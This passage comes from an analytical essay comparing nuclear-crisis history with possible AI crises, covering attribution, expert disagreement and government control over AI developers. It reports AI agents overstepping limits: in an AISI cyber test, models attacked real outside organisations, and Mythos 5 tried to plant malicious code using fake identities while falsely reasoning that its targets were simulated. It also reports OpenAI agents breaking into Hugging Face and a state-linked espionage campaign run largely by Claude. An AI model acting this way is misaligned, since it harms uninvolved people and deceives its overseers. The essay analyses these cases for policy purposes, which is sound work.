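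Intentions are also hard to infer from the evidence in a nuclear crisis. When a Soviet missile brought down the U-2 over Cuba, Kennedy's advisers knew whose missile it was but had to guess whether Moscow had ordered the attack.

### Four questions after an AI incident

Investigators of an AI incident would have to establish whether AI was involved, which model it was, who directed it and who is accountable for the harm. Suppose again that a gang uses an AI model to shut down hundreds of hospitals in one night.

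The hospitals' technicians would find damaged systems and traces of the intruders. These may look much the same whether a person or an AI model carried out the attack. Great speed would be a clue that an AI model was involved, but ordinary automated programs are fast too.

The developer probably has a record of the gang's requests if the model ran on the developer's computers, but has none if the gang ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The gang could also retrain an open-weight model so that it no longer behaved like the published version.

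A record of requests doesn't always identify the person who made them. If the gang had stolen someone's password, investigators would trace the requests to the account's owner, who is another victim. If it had stolen a copy of the model, it could run the copy privately, as with an open-weight model. After a loss of control, there would be no culprit for investigators to find.

Knowing all the facts still wouldn't settle who was responsible. A Chinese company might have published the model, an American company might have rented out the servers, and the gang might live in a third country. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for its own officials and for people it directs or controls, so both governments could deny responsibility for what the companies did. Many lawyers think a state must also try to stop serious harm coming from its territory, but governments disagree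 about how far this applies to cyberattacks. Washington could plausibly blame the Chinese developer, and Beijing the American host.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, closed accounts as it identified them, and notified the authorities and some of the targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes attempts to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, and judged "with high confidence" that the hackers belonged to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

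Anthropic established from its own records that its AI model Claude had been used. Identifying the people behind the hacking campaign took more inference. Anthropic's report did not explain how it had identified them, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets were ones that China's Ministry of State Security would want. The group also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not disclose.

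This is a reasonable case, but outsiders could not check it. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic published no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Responding to similar criticism, Klein said the company had shared such traces privately. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they might have wanted to be noticed.

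The day after Anthropic published its report, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the details but rejected "groundless accusations" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). China would probably have denied the accusation whatever Anthropic published, but Anthropic withheld so much that a government that wanted to doubt the accusation could easily do so.

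The episode was not an AI crisis, since spying is routine, nobody died, and Trump and Xi still met in May 2026. Anthropic (2026) has since linked another AI-aided operation, aimed at military intelligence in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, to Russian state espionage. Its evidence included a Russian-speaking operator and the choice of targets, and it noted that its conclusion agreed with earlier public reporting. In both cases, Anthropic could be certain that its own model had been used, but it had to use older methods of cyber investigation to identify the state.

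### The British test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave seven models a computer-security challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of those runs a model working by itself took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

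AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had transcripts of what each model had done, so a week later it could publish a list of the actions and the models responsible.

Deciding who was to blame was harder. AISI accepted part of the responsibility. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, the instructions also wrongly implied that the task could not be solved within the intended limits. But AISI did not think its mistakes fully explained the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the test.

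Anthropic at first drew attention to the testing. It said the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" AI agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws a distinction that is accurate and also suits the company. AISI had connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose, whereas in three other incidents that Anthropic had reported in July, Claude models had reached the internet through someone's mistake.

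Both organisations then examined the model's share of the blame and published their findings on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated repeats of the test, in which the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results.

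So Mythos 5 carried out the attack, Anthropic had trained a model that would do it, and AISI had created the conditions for it and failed to watch. Establishing this took 87 days from the first alert. Meanwhile, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most of its testing around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). No court or regulator has formally divided the blame, and The Record reported that incidents like this one had raised questions about liability and what companies must disclose.

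This case was unusually easy to investigate because the testers had full transcripts, the developer cooperated, and their governments are allies. If the agent had instead damaged a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to British government computers running an American model with its safeguards switched off. The true explanation, that nobody had ordered the attack, would have sounded like an excuse.

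### The origin of COVID-19

The United States and China have already had one long dispute about the cause of a disaster that hurt them both, the COVID-19 pandemic. The first known cases appeared in Wuhan in December 2019. By March 2020, without waiting for an investigation, Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus" and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the American army might have brought it to Wuhan.

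The World Health Organization (WHO) sent an international team to Wuhan in early 2021 to study the origin of Covid-19. The team called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", but it had not received all the data it wanted on early patients, and the WHO's director-general said the question needed more study. That July, China rejected a plan for a second phase that would have included audits of laboratories. American intelligence agencies have never agreed on the origin. By early 2025 the CIA, the FBI and the Energy Department leaned towards a laboratory accident, though the CIA and the Energy Department did so with low confidence. Other agencies leaned towards natural infection or took no position.

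The dispute made cooperation harder because it turned scientific questions into accusations. A government that expects blame has reason to withhold evidence, and others take its secrecy as a sign of guilt, as American officials did with Saddam Hussein's. Trump accused the WHO of helping China hide the outbreak, and in 2020 he began to withdraw the United States from the organisation, where the two countries would normally have worked together. Relations were already poor after two years of trade war, so the argument over the virus was not the only obstacle to cooperation.

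An investigation into an AI disaster could run into the same problem. If American investigators asked a Chinese developer for its records, the Chinese government would have to decide whether to hand over evidence that might show its own company was at fault. It might also worry about revealing how its best models work. The records might settle the question more firmly than any surviving evidence from Wuhan could, but a frightened company could delete them in minutes.

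### Officials in a simulated AI crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran over two months, starting in spring 2025. Current or former American officials filled seventeen of the fifty places, and analysts filled the rest. One of the four groups was all officials. Each group spent two hours playing the president's senior national security advisers.

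The players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks were happening around the world. Nobody could tell them who was responsible. The responses they favored depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
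| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| Rogue AI agent | Quickly lock down networks to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China for help with computer networks. They could agree on some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over. But uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive action.

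In the second half, set a week later, the organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. All four groups then said that cooperation with China would be vital and that a private channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, would help. They also wanted a way to tell quickly where an AI agent had come from and whether an attack was deliberate. They noted that the government would depend on private companies for much of the expertise and information.

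The week was part of the script, so it is not an estimate of how long attribution would really take. The players also had no reason to doubt the answer, and nobody played China. In a real crisis, American officials might learn that an AI agent was responsible only after they had begun to mobilise against China, and Chinese officials might not believe them.

RAND has since run a similar exercise on a biological threat. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better disease surveillance and more intelligence gathering among the capabilities the exercise suggested. Both would help investigators, but neither would have settled the argument over COVID-19 if China had still withheld its data.

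### How much proof governments need

One objection is that governments act on what they believe caused an event, whether or not anyone has proved it. In February 1898 the American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour. Newspapers blamed Spain, a naval inquiry blamed a mine without saying who had laid it, and by the end of April the United States and Spain were at war. A study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded in 1976 that the cause was probably a fire in the ship's coal bunker.

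An unproven belief about what happened can also calm a crisis. Two days after an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022, India said a technical malfunction had led to an accidental launch. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation and didn't get one, but it did not retaliate.

Governments may not need proof of who was responsible for an attack before they cooperate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States is deciding whether to share network data with China after an attack. Sharing is worth 60 if a rogue AI agent was responsible and −90 if China was, and not sharing is worth zero. If *p* is the probability that China was responsible, the expected value of sharing is 60(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.4. American officials would therefore share the data if they put the chance that China was responsible at 30 percent, but not at 50 percent. China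 would make the same calculation about the United States, so the two would cooperate only if each thought the other was fairly unlikely to be responsible.

Attribution matters because it changes beliefs, and weak evidence can be enough when a government wants to believe it. The objection is therefore largely right, but not very reassuring about AI. The United States and China already strongly suspect each other, so they may need better evidence than friendlier countries would. A shock would also have to meet the other criteria for a useful warning shot, such as coming early enough.

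### What company records can add

AI incidents may be easier to trace than many other cyberattacks. The American government did not publicly blame North Korea for the May 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack until that December, whereas Anthropic mapped the 2025 espionage campaign in ten days. Company records can also contain the instructions a user gave the model, which are evidence of intent that radioactive debris cannot provide. When nobody gave such instructions, investigators can read the model's written reasoning, although Järviniemi and colleagues warn that it can contain invalid justifications that make misbehaviour harder to analyse.

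The records are useful only if somebody searches them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude had got into outsiders' systems. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic could reconstruct the January incident in detail, but did not learn of it until about seven months after it happened.

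A rival government would also have to believe the records. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent American group that evaluates AI models, investigate the four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff. An outside investigator makes it harder for a company to hide its mistakes. But after an attack on China, officials in Beijing might not trust an American investigator much more than an American company.

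Attackers can avoid leaving such records by running an open-weight model, or one of their own, on their own computers. Saade told CyberScoop that she would expect a Chinese state group to do this. If she is right, the attackers that companies trace will mostly be those who were careless or didn't mind being discovered, and the AI attacks most likely to set two governments against each other will be harder to trace.

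## How far experts agree on the danger

A government that knew what caused an AI disaster would still have to ask experts how bad the next one might be. AI experts disagree about the danger far more than nuclear scientists disagreed about what a bomb does to a city. But nuclear scientists also had long disputes, including one about fallout, the harm that the 1963 test ban dealt with most directly.

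### What everyone knew about the bomb

By 1950 few scientists disputed the immediate effects of an atomic bomb. American and Japanese teams had surveyed the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and doctors had treated people with burns and acute radiation sickness. That year the American government published much of what they had learned in a handbook, *The Effects of Atomic Weapons*.

Scientists could also predict the blast from bombs nobody had built yet. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the bomb's power, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful does similar damage ten times as far away. The Hiroshima bomb, at about 15 kilotons, wrecked most buildings within roughly a mile. A 15-megaton bomb would do the same within roughly ten miles.

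Other matters were much less certain. Nobody knew how much harm low doses of radiation from distant tests did, or how reliably instruments could detect underground tests. In the 1980s scientists began to argue about what the smoke from burning cities would do to the climate.

### Castle Bravo

Fallout became a political issue after Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini on 1 March 1954. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the yield.

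The Japanese fishing boat Lucky Dragon No. 5 was about 80 miles away, outside the area that the United States had told ships to avoid. White ash from the shattered coral fell on its 23 crew members for several hours. They reached home two weeks later with burns, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Fallout also reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders, whom American forces evacuated two or three days after the test.

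Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said the boat must have been well inside the danger area. The commission didn't publish a proper account of how far the fallout had spread until February 1955. By then Japanese chemists had analysed the ash themselves, and inspectors with Geiger counters had found radioactive tuna in the fish markets. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs, and the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing.

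Castle Bravo was an accident rather than a nuclear crisis, because no government was threatening another. It was more like an AI accident in which an experiment goes beyond what its designers predicted and hurts people who had nothing to do with it. It is a discouraging precedent because, although the evidence was vivid and the cause was clear, test-ban talks did not begin until more than four years later and the treaty took nine years.

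### Pauling, Teller and the dispute over low doses

In June 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published the first major American review of what radiation does to living things. Its geneticists concluded that any dose to the reproductive organs causes some harmful mutations. They also estimated that fallout at the recent rate of testing would give the average American about a thirtieth of the dose from medical X-rays. People on both sides of the argument over testing could therefore quote the review.

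In August 1958, a UN scientific committee of fifteen countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, reported that even the smallest doses of radiation might do genetic harm. Its estimates of leukaemia from fallout started at zero, because there might be a dose below which radiation caused none. The members voted down a Soviet proposal to say that nuclear tests should stop immediately, but they agreed that ending the contamination from nuclear explosions would be good for human health.

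The best-known scientists on opposing sides were the chemist Linus Pauling and the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb. In January 1958 Pauling gave the UN a petition against nuclear testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Teller wrote that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. They debated on California television that February.

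Teller and Pauling disagreed partly about how to describe the same number. Suppose fallout gave each of the world's three billion people an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. No individual would have much reason to worry, but 30,000 people would die. Teller emphasised the small individual risk and Pauling the total. They also disagreed about whether low doses caused any deaths, and about whether the tests were worth any deaths at all. More data could have settled only the first of these two questions.

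### Agreement before consensus

The three nuclear powers stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 and signed the test ban in 1963, before scientists had agreed on whether there was a safe dose of radiation. In a televised speech on 26 July 1963, Kennedy conceded that the number of people harmed by fallout might seem statistically small, but said that the loss of even one life "should be of concern to us all".

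This was possible because the remedy didn't depend on the size of the harm. Banning atmospheric tests would reduce fallout whether it would kill a few people or a great many. The dispute over underground tests damaged the negotiations more because it was about whether a ban would work. Scientists from both sides had proposed a detection system in 1958, but new American data soon cast doubt on it, and the treaty left underground tests out.

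Nuclear winter is a later example. In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the northern hemisphere, even in summer. Three years later Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a more detailed climate model, found a much milder cooling. Scientists still disagree, mostly about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air. Mikhail Gorbachev said years afterwards that this research had been a great stimulus to act. Leaders' memories of their own motives aren't very reliable, but the superpowers did sign the INF Treaty in 1987 before scientists had settled the question.

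### How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

The usual source for what AI researchers think is a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among the 1,321 people who got this version of the question, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

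The gap between those two figures shows how much the researchers disagreed. Half of them answered 5 percent or less, contributing at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent.

Advocates of strict limits on AI sometimes describe this as agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, poses a significant threat. It cites, among other evidence, the 2023 survey, in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That figure is alarming for a technology that companies are racing to build, but most respondents put the chance below 10 percent. When the question was worded differently,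 the share giving at least a 10 percent chance rose as high as 51 percent, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

The survey is three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Researchers still use it because no newer survey is as large. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compared its results with the answers 241 AI models gave to the same question. The models learned from what people have written, so their estimates are not independent evidence.

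The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the question, and the average answer was about 50 percent. People who go to such events are more worried than most, and the organisers had also added the condition that AI development continued "unimpeded".

Even the most distinguished AI researchers disagree about how likely disaster is. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the work on neural networks behind modern AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent, Bengio's as 20 percent and LeCun's as less than 0.01 percent. The people on the list don't all define disaster the same way, but that is unlikely to explain why Bengio's estimate is more than two thousand times LeCun's.

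### How soon, by what route, and what would count as evidence

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked instead about machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates should have been close together, because anything a worker does is a task.

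Experts also worry about different routes to disaster. In its preliminary report, published in July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) mentions amateurs using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, AI agents that escape control, unexpected interactions between agents, and the concentration of power in a few companies and countries. The panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about AI and biological attacks. These routes call for different remedies, since better control of AI agents would do little to stop a gang with an open-weight model.

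*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts assessed a long list of AI risks using the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Their judgments of severity differed most for the extreme outcomes. They could base their estimates for cybercrime on past cases, but misalignment and the concentration of power have no such record. Part of the disagreement was about values, as in the dispute between Pauling and Teller. More data might show who is exposed to a risk without settling who should be responsible for it.

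According to the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and more than a hundred experts wrote, experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The report, published in February 2026, traces this partly to different expectations of what future AI systems will be able to do and how people will use them. Experts also disagree about evidence, partly because waiting for it could be dangerous. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof.

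### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is AI's closest equivalent to the radiation committee of the 1950s. Its 40 members include two Americans and two Chinese. The UN General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

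The panel's preliminary report finds that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. It presents these findings as the panel's broad consensus, though members need not endorse every point. It doesn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The panel has no mandate to examine military AI, so it can't assess an AI error in a military standoff, the kind of AI crisis most like a nuclear one.

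In September the panel published a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers had long thought that loss of control would require an AI with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed the AI to do so. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, says that all three were present "in a real system, not a laboratory". The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't present the uncertainty as reassuring.

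A further brief, on helping countries to develop and use AI, came out in November, and the first full report is due in 2027. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels can lead to collective action if they are scientifically credible and politically legitimate. The American vote against the panel is a problem for its legitimacy. In the 1950s, by contrast, the American government had a seat on the radiation committee, whether or not it liked what the committee wrote.

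### Two views from November 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models from human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems would be in charge, and people would have no more chance of stopping them than one person would have of stopping the American military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

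A few days later Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year alone was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. In that interview, published by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, he also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers don't slow down. His evidence included hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, and admits this view is not widely held.

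In the same week, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They also expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think the pace of social change will depend on "the speed of human and organizational change more than progress in capabilities". For example, an AI system might discover a drug in a day, but clinical trials would still take years unless people found a better way to run them.

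Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They want society to get better at withstanding AI's harms, because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available whatever any developer does.

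Christiano and his opponents are partly looking at different evidence. A mathematical proof is a task with a checkable answer, so hundreds of proofs don't contradict the claim that AI is still poor at open-ended research. They disagree mainly about whether a very capable AI system would have to wait for people to give it power. Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still become too capable for people to control. If he is right, slow-moving hospitals and ministries would not stop it. The Hugging Face break-in gives his side some support, since nobody had authorised the agents to go there, but people did stop them.

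Other experts seem to be divided in a similar way. The UN panel's preliminary report describes an exercise in which economists, AI researchers and forecasters estimated AI's effect on the American economy. They disagreed much more about what would follow from a given rate of progress than about how fast AI would advance. The panel also notes that among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by about 15 percent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. These findings support Kapoor and colleagues on the importance of institutions, but offer little evidence about an AI system that ignored those institutions.

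AI experts disagree about what to do and about whether the proposed remedies would work. After an AI shock, a government that listened to Christiano might seek a pause, while one that listened to Kapoor and colleagues might spend money on protecting hospitals and power grids. Pauling and Teller also disagreed about what to do, but nobody doubted that a ban on atmospheric tests would reduce fallout.

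### Why nobody can measure the worst AI outcome

A full nuclear war has never happened either, but scientists could estimate how many people one would kill. They knew what one bomb did to a city, how the damage grew with the size of the bomb, and roughly how many bombs each side had. The long-term effects were uncertain, but the immediate ones were bad enough to frighten leaders.

Nobody has measured even a small AI takeover, and no equivalent of the cube-root rule shows how the danger grows as models improve. An agent that breaks into one company's computers might be an early version of one that could seize power, or it might have succeeded only because the company had poor security. The panel's September brief treats the security failures as the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face incident, but it treats the way developers train AI agents as the graver concern.

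Rivals could also check nuclear measurements for themselves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the INF Treaty, whose inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. AI researchers have methods for examining what happens inside a model, but none that the whole field would accept as proof that the model is safe or dangerous. An American company that found signs of danger in its own model would have trouble convincing sceptics at home, let alone the Chinese government.

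### Whether leaders need a consensus

Leaders may not need experts to agree, because they usually listen to only a few of them. In June 1957 Teller and two other physicists told Eisenhower that more testing would produce "clean" bombs with hardly any fallout, and he became less interested in a test ban. After Sputnik that autumn he appointed a science adviser, James Killian, and a new advisory committee. Its members told him in spring 1958 that a ban would serve American interests, and in August he offered the Soviet Union talks, although the scientific dispute was no closer to being settled.

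Vivid evidence can also matter. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, recalled telling him that rain washed fallout out of the clouds. The president asked whether there was fallout in the rain outside, and when Wiesner said yes, Kennedy looked out the window in silence for several minutes.

These examples are good evidence that governments need not wait for a consensus on AI, but governments can also ignore their advisers. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated in 1958 that tests would eventually kill about 10,000 people per megaton. In July 1961 he urged Khrushchev not to resume testing. Khrushchev told him in front of colleagues to leave politics to the politicians, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that September.

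An agreement also needs leaders on both sides to accept compatible advice. If experts disagree widely, each leader can easily find a respected expert who supports what the government already wants to do. An American president who wanted to stay ahead in AI could cite LeCun's estimate, and one who wanted a pause could cite Christiano's. A shock might change which of them the president listened to, but Chinese leaders would choose their own advisers and might choose ones with a different view.

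## Whether leaders could commit those who build the technology

If an American president took Christiano's advice after an AI shock and agreed with Xi Jinping on a pause, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to carry it out, though none of them had agreed to it. Kennedy did not face this problem in 1963, because the American government owned every nuclear weapon in the country and the material needed to make more.

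### Who owned the bomb

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all the uranium and plutonium in the country that could make a bomb explode. Private citizens couldn't patent atomic weapons, and information about those weapons was secret from the moment someone thought of it, whether or not that person worked for the government.

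Private companies still did much of the work. Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. But they were contractors using the government's money and materials, and they couldn't sell what they produced to anyone else. President Kennedy could cancel a nuclear test simply by telling the Atomic Energy Commission.

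The Soviet state owned all industry, and a single ministry, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, ran the nuclear programme. Khrushchev led both the party and the government. He needed the support of the Presidium, which didn't block the agreements he wanted in 1963 but removed him in October 1964.

Very few people had to agree to the secret concession Kennedy offered Khrushchev on the missiles in Turkey. Only eight advisers were in the room when he decided to make the offer. They didn't ask Turkey or tell the rest of the group advising Kennedy on the crisis. The Americans had dismantled the missiles by the end of April 1963. It is hard to imagine a president secretly trading away a company's best AI model, since the company's managers, investors and customers would soon notice.

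### Orders that did not reach everyone

Even so, neither leader fully controlled his own side during the missile crisis. On 27 October, two Soviet generals ordered the attack on the American U-2 after failing to reach their commander, Issa Pliyev. The defence minister in Moscow later told them they had been hasty. On the same day, another U-2 strayed over Siberia, and Kennedy remarked that there was always somebody who didn't get the word. American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles had taken off from Alaska to protect the plane.

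The most alarming case that day was the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. American ships dropped small practice charges to make it surface, and it was too deep to receive radio messages from Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners have doubted parts of this story, but nobody disputes that the submarine had the torpedo and was out of contact.

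Fidel Castro posed a different problem because he led his own country. He learned from the radio that Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles, and he refused to let United Nations inspectors into Cuba to check. Soviet crews instead had to uncover the missiles on the decks of their ships so that American aircraft could count them. Castro also refused until 19 November to give up Soviet bombers that Kennedy wanted removed, although Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, had spent more than two weeks in Havana trying to persuade him.

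These failures could have started a war, but they didn't prevent an agreement. The generals and the submarine crew went back to obeying orders, and Castro could obstruct the withdrawal but couldn't fire the long-range missiles himself. The test ban was even easier to keep, because a nuclear test takes months to prepare and a junior officer can't carry one out by accident.

### The Senate's price

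Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the test ban. The conditions that had won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff became known as the safeguards. The United States would continue an aggressive programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and get better at detecting other countries' tests. On 24 September 1963 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, fourteen more than he needed.

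The safeguards help explain why the treaty did little to slow weapons development. Kennedy promised the people who could have stopped him that most of their work would continue, which helped him win their support. Later presidents sometimes failed to get the Senate votes they needed. In 1999 the Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban by 51 to 48, three years after President Clinton signed it.

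A president can make an executive agreement without Senate approval, as Kennedy did with the hotline. This works well when only the government has to act, but it would not by itself give a president new legal power over a private company.

### Three powers an AI agreement would need

To keep a promise about AI, a government would need to be able to find out what developers are doing, order them to stop, and prevent anyone else from continuing the work. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments had all three powers at home because they owned their nuclear weapons programs.

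| Power | For the 1963 test ban | For a limit on training AI models |
|---|---|---|
| To know | The government carried out every test itself | Find out which companies are training which models, including ones they haven't released |
| To order a stop | An instruction to a government agency or ministry | A legal order that a company must obey and a court will uphold |
| To prevent others from carrying on | Nobody else in the country had fissile material for a bomb | Control published models, rented computers and developers abroad |

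A government might have one of these powers without the others. It could know exactly what a company was training but have no legal way to stop it. Or it could shut down the three leading companies while a fourth continued with an open-weight model.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States government showed in June 2026 that it could get a leading AI model withdrawn within hours. On 12 June, a Commerce Department directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

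Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had heard of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. It said the flaws this exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too, but it obeyed the directive. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the department let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

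The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. Such letters are fairly common in the chip trade with China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Being able to skip that review might be very useful to a president who wanted to act quickly after a shock.

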